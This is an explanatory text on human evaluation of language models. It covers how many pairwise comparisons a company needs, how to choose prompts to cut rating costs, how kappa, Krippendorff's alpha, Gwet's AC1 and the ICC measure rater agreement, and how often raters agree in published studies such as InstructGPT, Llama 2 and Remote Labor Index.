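The correction for raters' mistakes is unnecessary if raters disagree because some like brief answers and others like detail, since neither preference is wrong. The company wants to know how often people prefer the new version, and if that is 55% of the time, 784 comparisons are enough. The correction is also unnecessary if the 55% came from earlier ratings, because raters' mistakes have already pulled that figure towards 50%.

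**Some pairs may be harder than others.** Suppose raters always get 46% of pairs right and guess on the other 54%. They agree 73% of the time, since two guesses match half the time. But 27% of their judgements are wrong, rather than the 16% expected if all pairs were equally hard. If the new version is better in 55% of both the easy and the hard pairs, its measured win rate is only 52.3%. The company would need about 3,700 comparisons, which would cost $15,400.

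**Raters may make the same mistakes.** If most of them misjudge answers written in a confident tone, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and buying more comparisons won't correct the result.

**One rater's judgements may be correlated.** If ten raters do 78 comparisons each, and one of them prefers bullet points, that preference affects all 78. Even a correlation of 0.01 between judgements by the same rater raises the number of comparisons needed from 784 to about 1,390, if the extra ones come from new raters with the same workload. Lee checked for a similar problem, correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found almost none on Chatbot Arena, where users rarely repeat a prompt.

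Ties also add to the cost, because Lee's formula counts only comparisons in which the rater picks a winner. If raters call 30% of pairs a tie, the company has to pay for 1,120 comparisons to get 784 that count.

### Spending less on the same question

Running a small pilot first can save money. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 judgements, using them to estimate the win rate, and then working out whether the company can afford a full evaluation. A pilot will quickly identify an obvious winner, but it is less useful when the models are close. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies that about 730 are needed for 90% power. But with only 50 comparisons, the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be far higher or lower.

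Another way to reduce the cost is to combine expensive raters with cheap ones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for dividing a budget between the two. In its basic form, cheap raters judge everything, experts judge a random sample, and the difference between the two groups on that sample is used to correct the cheap raters' overall result. Suppose the cheap raters give the new version a 60% win rate overall. On the sample, they give it 61% and the experts give it 55%, which is 6 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 54%. The saving depends on how well the cheap ratings predict the experts'. A language model can also serve as the cheap rater if its ratings are good enough.

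A company can also choose its prompts more carefully. If both versions answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", paying someone to compare them wastes money. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to put the most informative comparisons first. They had pairs of models respond to 100 prompts from each of five datasets, then sorted the prompts by how much the two models differed in the probabilities they had given to the words they produced. Raters then chose the better response or declared a tie.

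In comparisons between two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, the top fifth of the sorted prompts produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. In comparisons between two sizes of another model, Dolly, the best version of the method reduced ties by 22%. The method helped less with models from different families, which tied less often to begin with. In comparisons between Flan-T5 and Dolly, one version reduced ties by about 10% and the other slightly increased them. These models were small by today's standards. The method also needs the models' word probabilities, which a company has for its own models but may not be able to get for a competitor's.

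A large reduction in ties saves only a modest amount of money. If 30% of random comparisons are ties and better prompts cut that share by 54%, the company needs about 910 comparisons instead of 1,120. This saves about $875 in rater pay, but the company has to start with about 4,500 prompts and use only the top fifth.

Later work has found savings of a similar size. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested several ways to choose texts for evaluating translation and summarization. The best method for translation picked the texts on which the models' outputs differed most. Their methods needed about 70% as many human ratings as random selection to rank the models equally well. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports savings on 23 datasets, but its method relies on reference answers and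 does not cover human preferences.

Lee's analysis suggests a limit to these savings. If one model has a small advantage on every kind of prompt, no allocation of comparisons does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. Concentrating on certain kinds of prompt helps only when most of the difference between the models lies there, which Lee found to be uncommon. This is compatible with Boubdir and colleagues' result, because their method saves money mainly by avoiding ties, which Lee leaves out.

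Choosing prompts in this way also changes what the win rate means. Suppose the two versions respond very differently to a fifth of users' prompts and only slightly differently to the rest. The new version wins 60% of comparisons in the first group and 47% in the second. An evaluation that used only the prompts with the biggest differences would show a clear improvement, but the new version's win rate across all prompts is 49.6%. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can over-represent some challenges and under-represent areas where the models behave alike. It could also miss a fault that both versions share, such as giving the same dangerous medical advice.

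They recommend using the method to decide which prompts raters should see first, not to exclude the rest. A company that can't afford to rate them all could add a random sample of the rest and give those results more weight, so that each kind of prompt counts as much as it does in ordinary use. The estimate would be less biased but also less precise for the same number of comparisons, so the company would save less.

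## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest way to measure inter-rater agreement is to count how often raters give the same judgement. If two people label 100 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe and choose the same label for 92 of them, their percentage agreement is 92%. With more than two raters, researchers usually average the agreement across every pair of raters. If two of three raters call a response safe and the third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that response is 33%. This is the lowest possible figure for three raters and two labels, because at least two raters must choose the same label.

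Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but how much of it to expect by chance depends on how many options raters have. Two raters who click at random agree half the time when they choose between two responses, and only one time in seven when they score a response from 1 to 7. Agreement of 60% would therefore be poor for pairwise comparisons but good for exact scores on a seven-point scale.

Percent agreement depends partly on how common each label is. If two raters each label a random 94% of responses safe without reading them, they will agree about 89% of the time.

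Long checklists raise the figure in a similar way. Suppose two raters using InstructGPT's eleven yes/no questions agree 80% of the time on whether a response made something up, and 99% of the time on each of the other ten, which mostly concern rarer faults. Their agreement over the whole checklist is 97%, even though they disagree on the first question for one response in five. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People who disagree about which animal it shows will still agree that it isn't a horse, so adding more animals to the checklist raises their overall agreement.

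### Allowing for chance

Most alternatives to the raw percentage use the same formula:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed is the percentage agreement, and expected is an estimate of how often the raters would agree by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative result means they agreed less often than that.

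InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If raters must pick a winner and the better response is equally likely to appear on either side of the screen, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46. This equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. The same quantity appears in the shortcut for estimating how many more comparisons a company needs when its raters make mistakes.

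The best-known statistics differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, is for two raters and bases expected agreement on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater calls a share p₁ of the responses safe and the other calls a share p₂ safe, expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the probability that both say "safe" plus the probability that both say "unsafe".

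Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, pools the labels from all the raters to calculate expected agreement. If p is the overall share of "safe" labels and the rest are "unsafe", expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own share instead, so the two kappas differ when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose one rater calls 10 of 100 responses unsafe, the other calls 30 unsafe, and they agree on 76. Expected agreement is 66% with separate shares and 68% with pooled shares, so Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Fleiss' is 0.25.

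Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha calculates D_e from the raters' pooled label shares, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own shares. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha differs from the pooled kappa only by a correction for sample size, which multiplies expected disagreement by 200/199 for 200 labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, is therefore slightly wrong to describe alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item.

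Gwet's AC1, from 2001, uses pooled shares in a different formula. With two labels, expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of either label. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this can never exceed 0.5. As one label becomes more common, expected agreement rises towards 1 in both kappas but falls towards 0 in AC1. With more than two labels, the formula sums p(1 − p) over all labels and divides by the number of labels minus one.

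On an ordered scale, ordinary kappa treats a 6 and a 7 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 7. Weighted kappa, alpha and AC2 (an extension of AC1) can give partial credit for scores that are close. If the penalty is the square of the distance, a six-point difference is penalized 36 times as much as a one-point difference.

The choice also depends on how many raters there are and whether they all labelled every response:

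| Statistic | Number of raters | Works with missing labels? | Works with ordered scales? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in its weighted form |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, with the same number of labels for each item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Yes | AC2 only |

A company that divides thousands of responses among 40 raters, with two people rating some responses and five rating others, would need to measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha or one of Gwet's statistics.

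### A worked example

Here are two samples of 100 responses, each labelled by two raters who disagree on eight. In both samples, only the first rater says "unsafe" on four of those eight responses, and only the second rater does on the other four.

| | Mostly safe sample | Balanced sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "safe" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 2 | 46 |
| Raters disagree | 8 | 8 |
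| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the mostly safe sample, each rater says "safe" 94 times and "unsafe" six times, and observed agreement is 0.92. For kappa, expected agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

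In the balanced sample, each rater uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.5 under both formulas. Both statistics are therefore (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

Kappa is much lower in the mostly safe sample because the agreement expected by chance was already high. The raters could have exceeded it by at most 11.3 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 3.3. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

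The raters also agreed much less often on unsafe responses in that sample. When one rater called a response unsafe, the other did so two times in six, compared with 46 times in 50 in the balanced sample.

Kappa can be zero when raters almost always agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored how easy it was to use models that analyse satellite images and maps. On one attribute they agreed on 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. On another attribute they agreed on all 14, and the study again reports kappa as 0.00. But if both raters gave all 14 models the same score, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

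*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on finding Persian equivalents for English idioms. Two native speakers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect (a real Persian idiom with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (not a real Persian idiom). They agreed on 95.9% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3, with a kappa of 0.58. They agreed less often on the answers from DeepSeek-R1, at 92.2%, but kappa was higher, at 0.87.

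Qwen3 hallucinated 94% of its idioms, so two raters assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 89% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more varied, with 56% hallucinated, 32% correct and 12% incorrect, so chance agreement was about 43%. Hosseini and colleagues think raters agreed so often about the weaker models because native speakers could easily spot the models' made-up idioms.

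### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Supporters of AC1 object that kappa is low in these cases only because one label was rare. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's argument that kappa calculates expected agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. But a rater who labels a soup recipe safe has probably read it and found nothing wrong.

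Kappa is also unstable when one label dominates. If the raters in the mostly safe sample had agreed on one unsafe response and 91 safe ones, instead of two and 90, kappa would have dropped from 0.29 to 0.16. With three unsafe and 89 safe, it would have risen to 0.39. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports AC2 because most of its Likert ratings fell into one category, where small differences in the ratings can change kappa a lot and even make it negative.

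Defenders of kappa can cite Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve, on any measure, when the items being rated are nearly all alike. On this view, a kappa of 0.29 is a fair description of the mostly safe sample. Between them, the raters flagged ten responses as unsafe but agreed on only two of those, which is little evidence that they can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

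Another objection is that AC1 can be high even if the raters don't read the responses. Menzner and Leidner point out that it can be positive for raters whose labels are independent. If two raters each labeled a random 94% of responses safe, their AC1 would be about 0.87 and their kappa about zero.

The case against AC1 seems stronger for rare faults. When nearly all the labels are the same, AC1 is close to the raw percentage agreement, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also found, so it has the weakness that correcting for chance was meant to remove. But a kappa calculated from so few unsafe labels is very imprecise. In the mostly safe sample, its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so the raters may be very poor at recognising unsafe responses or fairly good at it. To find out, the researchers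 would need to show them more responses that are likely to be unsafe.

The choice of statistic can make agreement on the same ratings look much higher or lower. In *LUNAR*, a test of how well models personalise their answers, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) had two raters score 100 artificial user requests from 1 to 5 on how human they seemed. The raters gave the same score 72.9% of the time and were never more than one point apart. The researchers reported an AC1 of 0.67, using AC1 instead of kappa because the scores were bunched at the top of the scale.

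The two raters' average scores were 4.79 and 4.73, so the great majority of their scores must have been 5s. If the rest were all 4s, kappa would have been about 0.26. The raters agreed that the requests seemed human, but they agreed much less about which ones seemed slightly less human.

### The reliability of a panel

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

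ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_residual)

Each V is a variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. V_responses is the variance in the average score that raters would give each response. V_raters is the variance in how strict the raters are. V_residual covers everything else, such as one rater's dislike of one response. If the three variances are 1.0, 0.3 and 1.2, the ICC is 1.0 / 2.5, or 0.40. A bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, counts towards V_responses, so it can raise the ICC.

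This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out V_raters. In this example it gives 1.0 / 2.2, or 0.45. If one rater scores three responses 5, 6 and 7 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, their scores are perfectly consistent but never agree. Consistency is enough when every rater scores every model, because a harsh rater lowers all the models' scores. If different raters score different models, a model could come last only because its rater was harsh, so absolute agreement is the better test.

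All these figures describe a single rater. Averaging several raters' scores gives a more reliable result, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable it will be:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. Each extra rater raises R by less than the one before. If r is 0.40, R is 0.57 with two raters, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten.

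*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of chatbots' answers to questions from spinal surgery patients, gives the ICC for one rater and for the average of three. The last column shows how many raters would be needed for a reliability of 0.80, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Quality scored | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
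| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | 0.35 | 22 |

A paper that reports 0.77 for quality and one that reports 0.52 could be describing the same raters. James labels the two figures ICC(2,k), for the average of k raters, and ICC(2,1), for one rater. Readers who miss the difference may think a single rater's score is much more reliable than it is.

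The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average rating becomes as raters are added. It assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are unrelated. Its predictions were close in *Better Together*, where raters judged the quality of intelligence reports. The average of two raters had a reliability of 0.50, from which the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. The measured values were 0.61 and 0.90.

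Even a highly reliable panel may disagree with an equally reliable one drawn from a different group of people.

### Single responses and whole models

Raters can disagree about most individual responses and still agree about which model is better. Suppose model A's true average score is 5.0 and model B's is 4.5, and any single score typically differs from its model's average by 1.5 points, independently of other scores. If a rater scores one response from each model, A comes out ahead only 59% of the time, and two such raters will agree on the winner about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But if each rater averages the scores of 200 responses from each model, the typical error in the gap between A and B is only 0.15 points. Each rater will then put A ahead more than 99.9% of the time, so they will almost always agree.

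*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports agreement at several levels. Three researchers on the project marked errors in 240 texts that four models had written from data such as weather forecasts and ice hockey results. Alpha was 0.37 for which words they marked as wrong, 0.58 for the number of errors in each text, and 0.90 for each model's average number of errors.

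Some of the disagreement about which words to mark was trivial. One rater might mark "5000 mAh" as the error and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", but both would count one error. Averaging over many texts removed much of the remaining noise. The four models also differed a lot in quality, which made them easier to rank. Raters would have agreed less about four versions of the same model.

Averaging doesn't help if raters have different ideas of what they are looking for. Song and colleagues also asked raters to mark statements that were misleading but not false. Agreement on these, measured by alpha, was 0.02 for words, 0.03 for texts and −0.07 for models.

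Agreement can also be low because it is measured within a narrow group of responses. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five experts score five models' answers to questions about companies' annual reports. Alpha for conciseness was near zero (0.01 to 0.05), but Mohsin calculated it separately for each model, and one model's answers may all be about equally concise. When the models were compared, all five experts gave Google's Gemini the lowest average score for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest or tied for highest.

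The experts agreed less about factual accuracy, where three ranked Gemini first and two ranked Anthropic's Claude first. A ranking that is stable across raters for one quality may not be stable for another, so researchers need to check each ranking they publish. One way is to calculate the ranking separately for each rater, as Mohsin's results allow.

Whether to measure agreement on average scores or on single responses depends on what the ratings are for. A company choosing between two models needs reliable averages, but to decide whether a particular answer about drug doses is safe to show to patients, it needs raters to agree on single responses. The reliability of the human scores also limits how closely an automatic score can match them.

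### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe their results with verbal labels that Landis and Koch proposed in the journal *Biometrics* in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted these divisions were arbitrary but thought they would be a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

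Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter than Landis and Koch's. They come from content analysis, the systematic classification of material such as news articles. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists in Germany, applies them to alpha: 0.80 or more is high, 0.67 to 0.79 is moderate, and anything lower is poor. A result of 0.65 is therefore "poor" by these cut-offs but "substantial" by Landis and Koch's.

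Scales for interpreting the ICC also differ. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" on Cicchetti's scale, which the pharmacists' study uses, but "poor" on Koo and Li's, which the spinal surgery study uses.

Applying one scale to different statistics causes further confusion. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement in the mostly safe sample would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using these labels for AC1.

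No single cut-off for reliability suits every purpose. A single-rater reliability of 0.40 may be enough for comparing two models over a thousand responses, but far too low for deciding which individual responses to delete. It is more useful to check how disagreement affects the result, for example by leaving out one rater's scores and seeing whether the winning model changes.

### What to report

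For the mostly safe sample, a good report could be quite short:

Two raters independently labelled the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed that 90 were safe and two were unsafe. They disagreed on the other eight, of which each rater labelled four unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.65).

A reader who prefers AC1 can calculate it from these counts. With more raters or labels, the full counts may have to go in a table, but the report should at least give the percentage agreement and how often raters used each label. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever looks best, and reporting at least one alternative.

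A study should also report how many raters judged each response, and whether its reliability figure is for a single rater or for the average of a panel's ratings. If it ranks models, it should report agreement on the ranking as well as on single responses. Raters often discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label, so agreement should be calculated from the labels they gave before the discussion.

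Publishing the label shares also helps readers catch mistakes. In another part of *FFE-HALLU*, models had to supply a Persian idiom that matched a definition. The paper reports that raters agreed on 94.0% of Qwen3's answers, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 87.5% of those from Google's Gemma, with a kappa of 0.66. But only about 69% of Qwen3's answers in this task were hallucinated, and Gemma's were split more evenly among the three labels. Given those shares and the reported agreement, kappa should be about 0.87 for Qwen3 and 0.81 for Gemma, so at least some of the published figures are probably wrong.

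## How often do raters agree about model responses?

Two raters choosing the better of two responses typically agree about three-quarters of the time. Published results range from 38% agreement to a reliability of 0.996, but much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks and statistics used rather than in how careful the raters were.

### Choosing the best response

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters hired through Scale AI chose the happiest of four continuations of a book passage or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Two raters chose the same continuation 38% of the time and the same summary 46% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25% agreement.

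Two of the researchers also judged a sample. They agreed with each other on 62% of continuations and 61% of summaries, but with the raters on only 44% of continuations and 38% of summaries. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 38% and 46%, apparently by mistake.) On summaries, raters agreed with one another slightly more than with the researchers, so they may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. Some raters, for instance, quickly tested a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied the post.

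In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters two summaries instead of four and trained them much more closely. Raters now agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On one set of comparisons they agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73 ± 4% of the time.

Part of the increase from 46% to 73% comes from having fewer options. Corrected for chance, the raters' agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The researchers' agreement barely changed, from 0.48 in the first project to 0.46 in the second, so the raters had reached the same level of agreement as the researchers.

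In the InstructGPT study, unscreened raters agreed with one another more often (77.3 ± 1.3% of the time) than screened raters did (72.6 ± 1.5%). Ouyang and colleagues call both rates quite high for such a complex task. The unscreened raters produced no training data, so they may have seen more comparisons between models of very different quality, such as GPT-3 and InstructGPT, where the better response is easier to spot.

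According to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant found that average agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers was poor, and that this agreement was not a reliable guide to the overall quality of a conversation.

### Judging freelance projects

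In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge whether an AI agent had done a freelance job well enough for a client to accept it. The index has 240 projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

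A rater compares the agent's work with the freelancer's and gives it one of three scores:

1. It is worse than the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It would be accepted, and it is better overall than the freelancer's.

The rater also writes a justification. Three raters judge each piece of work independently, and it passes if a majority give it a score of 2 or 3. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Raters had up to 20 minutes for each judgement and took 11.4 minutes on average.

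Raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the work passed. But the six agents' work passed on only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, so raters who rejected nearly everything without looking would also have agreed most of the time.

The published figures allow a rough correction for chance agreement. If 94.4% is the average over pairs of raters, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 8.4% of the pieces of work must have had a split vote. That is more than four times the share that passed, which averaged less than 2%. Depending on how the votes fell, chance agreement was between 91% and 94%, and kappa was between 0.1 and 0.4.

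The low pass rates are still reliable, because all three raters rejected about nine pieces of work in ten. Which few deserved to pass is less certain, so the researchers audited every piece of work marked as successful.

Raters also compared two agents' work on the same project and said which was closer to what the client wanted, or that the two were equally close. If both agents had completed the project, raters chose based on overall quality. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three options. Raters chose different agents only 5.9% of the time.

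The table below gives the results as percentages. The last column gives them after the usual correction for chance agreement, which makes the rows easier to compare, though the tasks still differ.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Judgement | Options | Chance | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Raters with raters | Happiest continuation | 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
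| Ziegler and colleagues | Raters with raters | Best summary | 4 | 25% | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Best summary | 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with researchers | Best summary | 4 | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with raters | Better summary | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Better summary | 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.54 |
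| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters | Better response | 2 | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out raters | Better response | 2 | 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Raters with raters | Pass or fail | 2 | 91–94% | 94.4% | 0.1–0.4 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Raters with raters | Better agent, or equal | 3 | 33% | 56.9% | 0.35 |

The highest percentage in the table may represent some of the weakest agreement.

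### Scores on a scale

Studies that use scales mostly report other statistics. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot models, three raters judged each comparison between two models for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the models compared. When raters scored single responses for safety from 1 to 5, AC2 was between 0.70 and 0.95.

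Raters agreed most about safety for models that rarely broke the rules. AC2 stays close to the raw percentage agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, so these figures are weak evidence that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness. The same caution applies to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to how much the user knows. Its raters scored accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction from 1 to 5, and AC2 ranged from 0.52 to 0.87.

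Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, report agreement that looks much worse. They built a dataset called UPHELD from conversations by professional writers. At each turn, five raters compared the writer's reply with a model's reply and scored how similar the two were in content (five levels) and style (three levels). The raters also judged whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue (yes or no). All five raters agreed on about 25% of items, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33.

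Unanimity among five people is a much stricter test than agreement between two. If four raters say yes and one says no, six of the ten pairs agree, but the item is not unanimous. If each of five raters independently picks the worse of two responses 16% of the time, any two of them will agree on 73% of items, but all five will agree on only 42%.

The agreement expected by chance also varies between UPHELD's three questions. Five raters answering at random would be unanimous on 0.2% of content scores, 1% of style scores and 6% of yes/no answers. If each rater called a random 80% of replies reasonable, they would be unanimous on 33% of replies. Kappa corrects for chance, so the kappa of 0.33 is easier to interpret than the 25%. It is about the same as the corrected figure for comparing two agents' freelance work.

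### The study that reported 0.996

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine raters score 300 responses from 0 to 100 and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, which is the reliability of the nine raters' average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.965 for a single rater, consistent with the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. Individual raters agreed almost perfectly, so averaging explains very little of the result.

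The choice of model could explain more. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest InstructGPT model. It answered questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions, and half of its responses were no longer than 77 characters. A model like this can answer one question correctly and the next with nonsense. Raters need little skill to score nonsense near zero, and reliability is high when responses differ a lot in quality.

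Even so, 0.965 is surprisingly high. If the responses' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a single rater's scores would typically be within about four points of the panel's average on a 101-point scale. The raters may have agreed so closely partly because they had clear descriptions of what each range of scores meant, because many responses obviously deserved the same score, or because the raters had very similar training. Tiwari says the raters worked independently but doesn't say who they were. The result is a poor guide to what a company should expect when it asks people to score long answers from current models.

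*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people score models on the kind of interpretation a qualitative researcher might write about a text excerpt. Scores for accuracy, nuance and coherence had a single-rater reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, measured with the version of the statistic that ignores differences in how strict the raters were.

The results below use different statistics, so their values are not directly comparable.

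| Study | Raters | What they scored | Scale | Statistic | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama 2* | 3 per item | Helpfulness | 7 points | AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *Llama 2* | 3 per item | Safety | 5 points | AC2 | 0.70–0.95 |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Study participants | Accuracy, comprehensibility, satisfaction | 5 points | AC2 | 0.52–0.87 |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 per item | Content, style, reasonableness | 5, 3 and 2 levels | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.33 |
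| Tiwari | 9 per item | Overall quality | 0–100 | ICC, average of nine | 0.996 |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Human panel | Accuracy, nuance, coherence | 5 points | ICC, one rater | 0.49–0.55 |

### What raises and lowers agreement

**How close the responses are** probably affects agreement most. The formula that InstructGPT's reward model uses to predict preferences implies that two raters agree 50% of the time when the responses have equal rewards, 61% when one response's reward is one point higher, 79% when it is two points higher and 91% when it is three points higher.

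Among the researchers on the summarisation project, agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same model trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. For raters, it ranged from 65% to 85%, although that range also reflects differences in skill, with less skilled raters at the lower end and more skilled raters at the upper end. Gooding and Mansoor found two extreme cases in the same dataset, each judged by 22 people. The judges split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, but all preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

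In *Llama 2*, raters agreed least when comparing models with similar win rates, such as the largest Llama 2 chatbot and ChatGPT, and most when one model clearly won. Some of that difference may come from the agreement statistic, AC2, which tends to rise when most labels favor the same model.

A project could raise its agreement rate by dropping all the close pairs, but the remaining data might be less useful. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with a mix of high and low agreement produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement.

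Dropping ties also raises the agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, while Mazeika and colleagues counted "equally close" as an answer. If half of the matching answers in the freelance comparisons were ties, leaving out every pair in which at least one rater called a tie would raise agreement from 57% to 83% without any change in the raters' judgements.

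Giving raters more options lowers the raw percentage agreement, and not only because chance agreement is lower. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, and found that two good raters often used the scale differently even when they ranked responses similarly. In pilot studies by Subasic and colleagues, people found five levels of style confusing, so the researchers cut the scale to three. People also struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers made that a yes-or-no question. A coarser scale hides some disagreements, but in this case they may have been mostly noise.

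Expertise has a less consistent effect. The researchers in the 2019 study agreed with each other far more than the raters did, but they had designed the task and written the instructions. A year later, raters with better training agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another. InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than its screened raters did. Understanding the task seems to improve agreement more than credentials do, at least for short texts that need no specialist knowledge.

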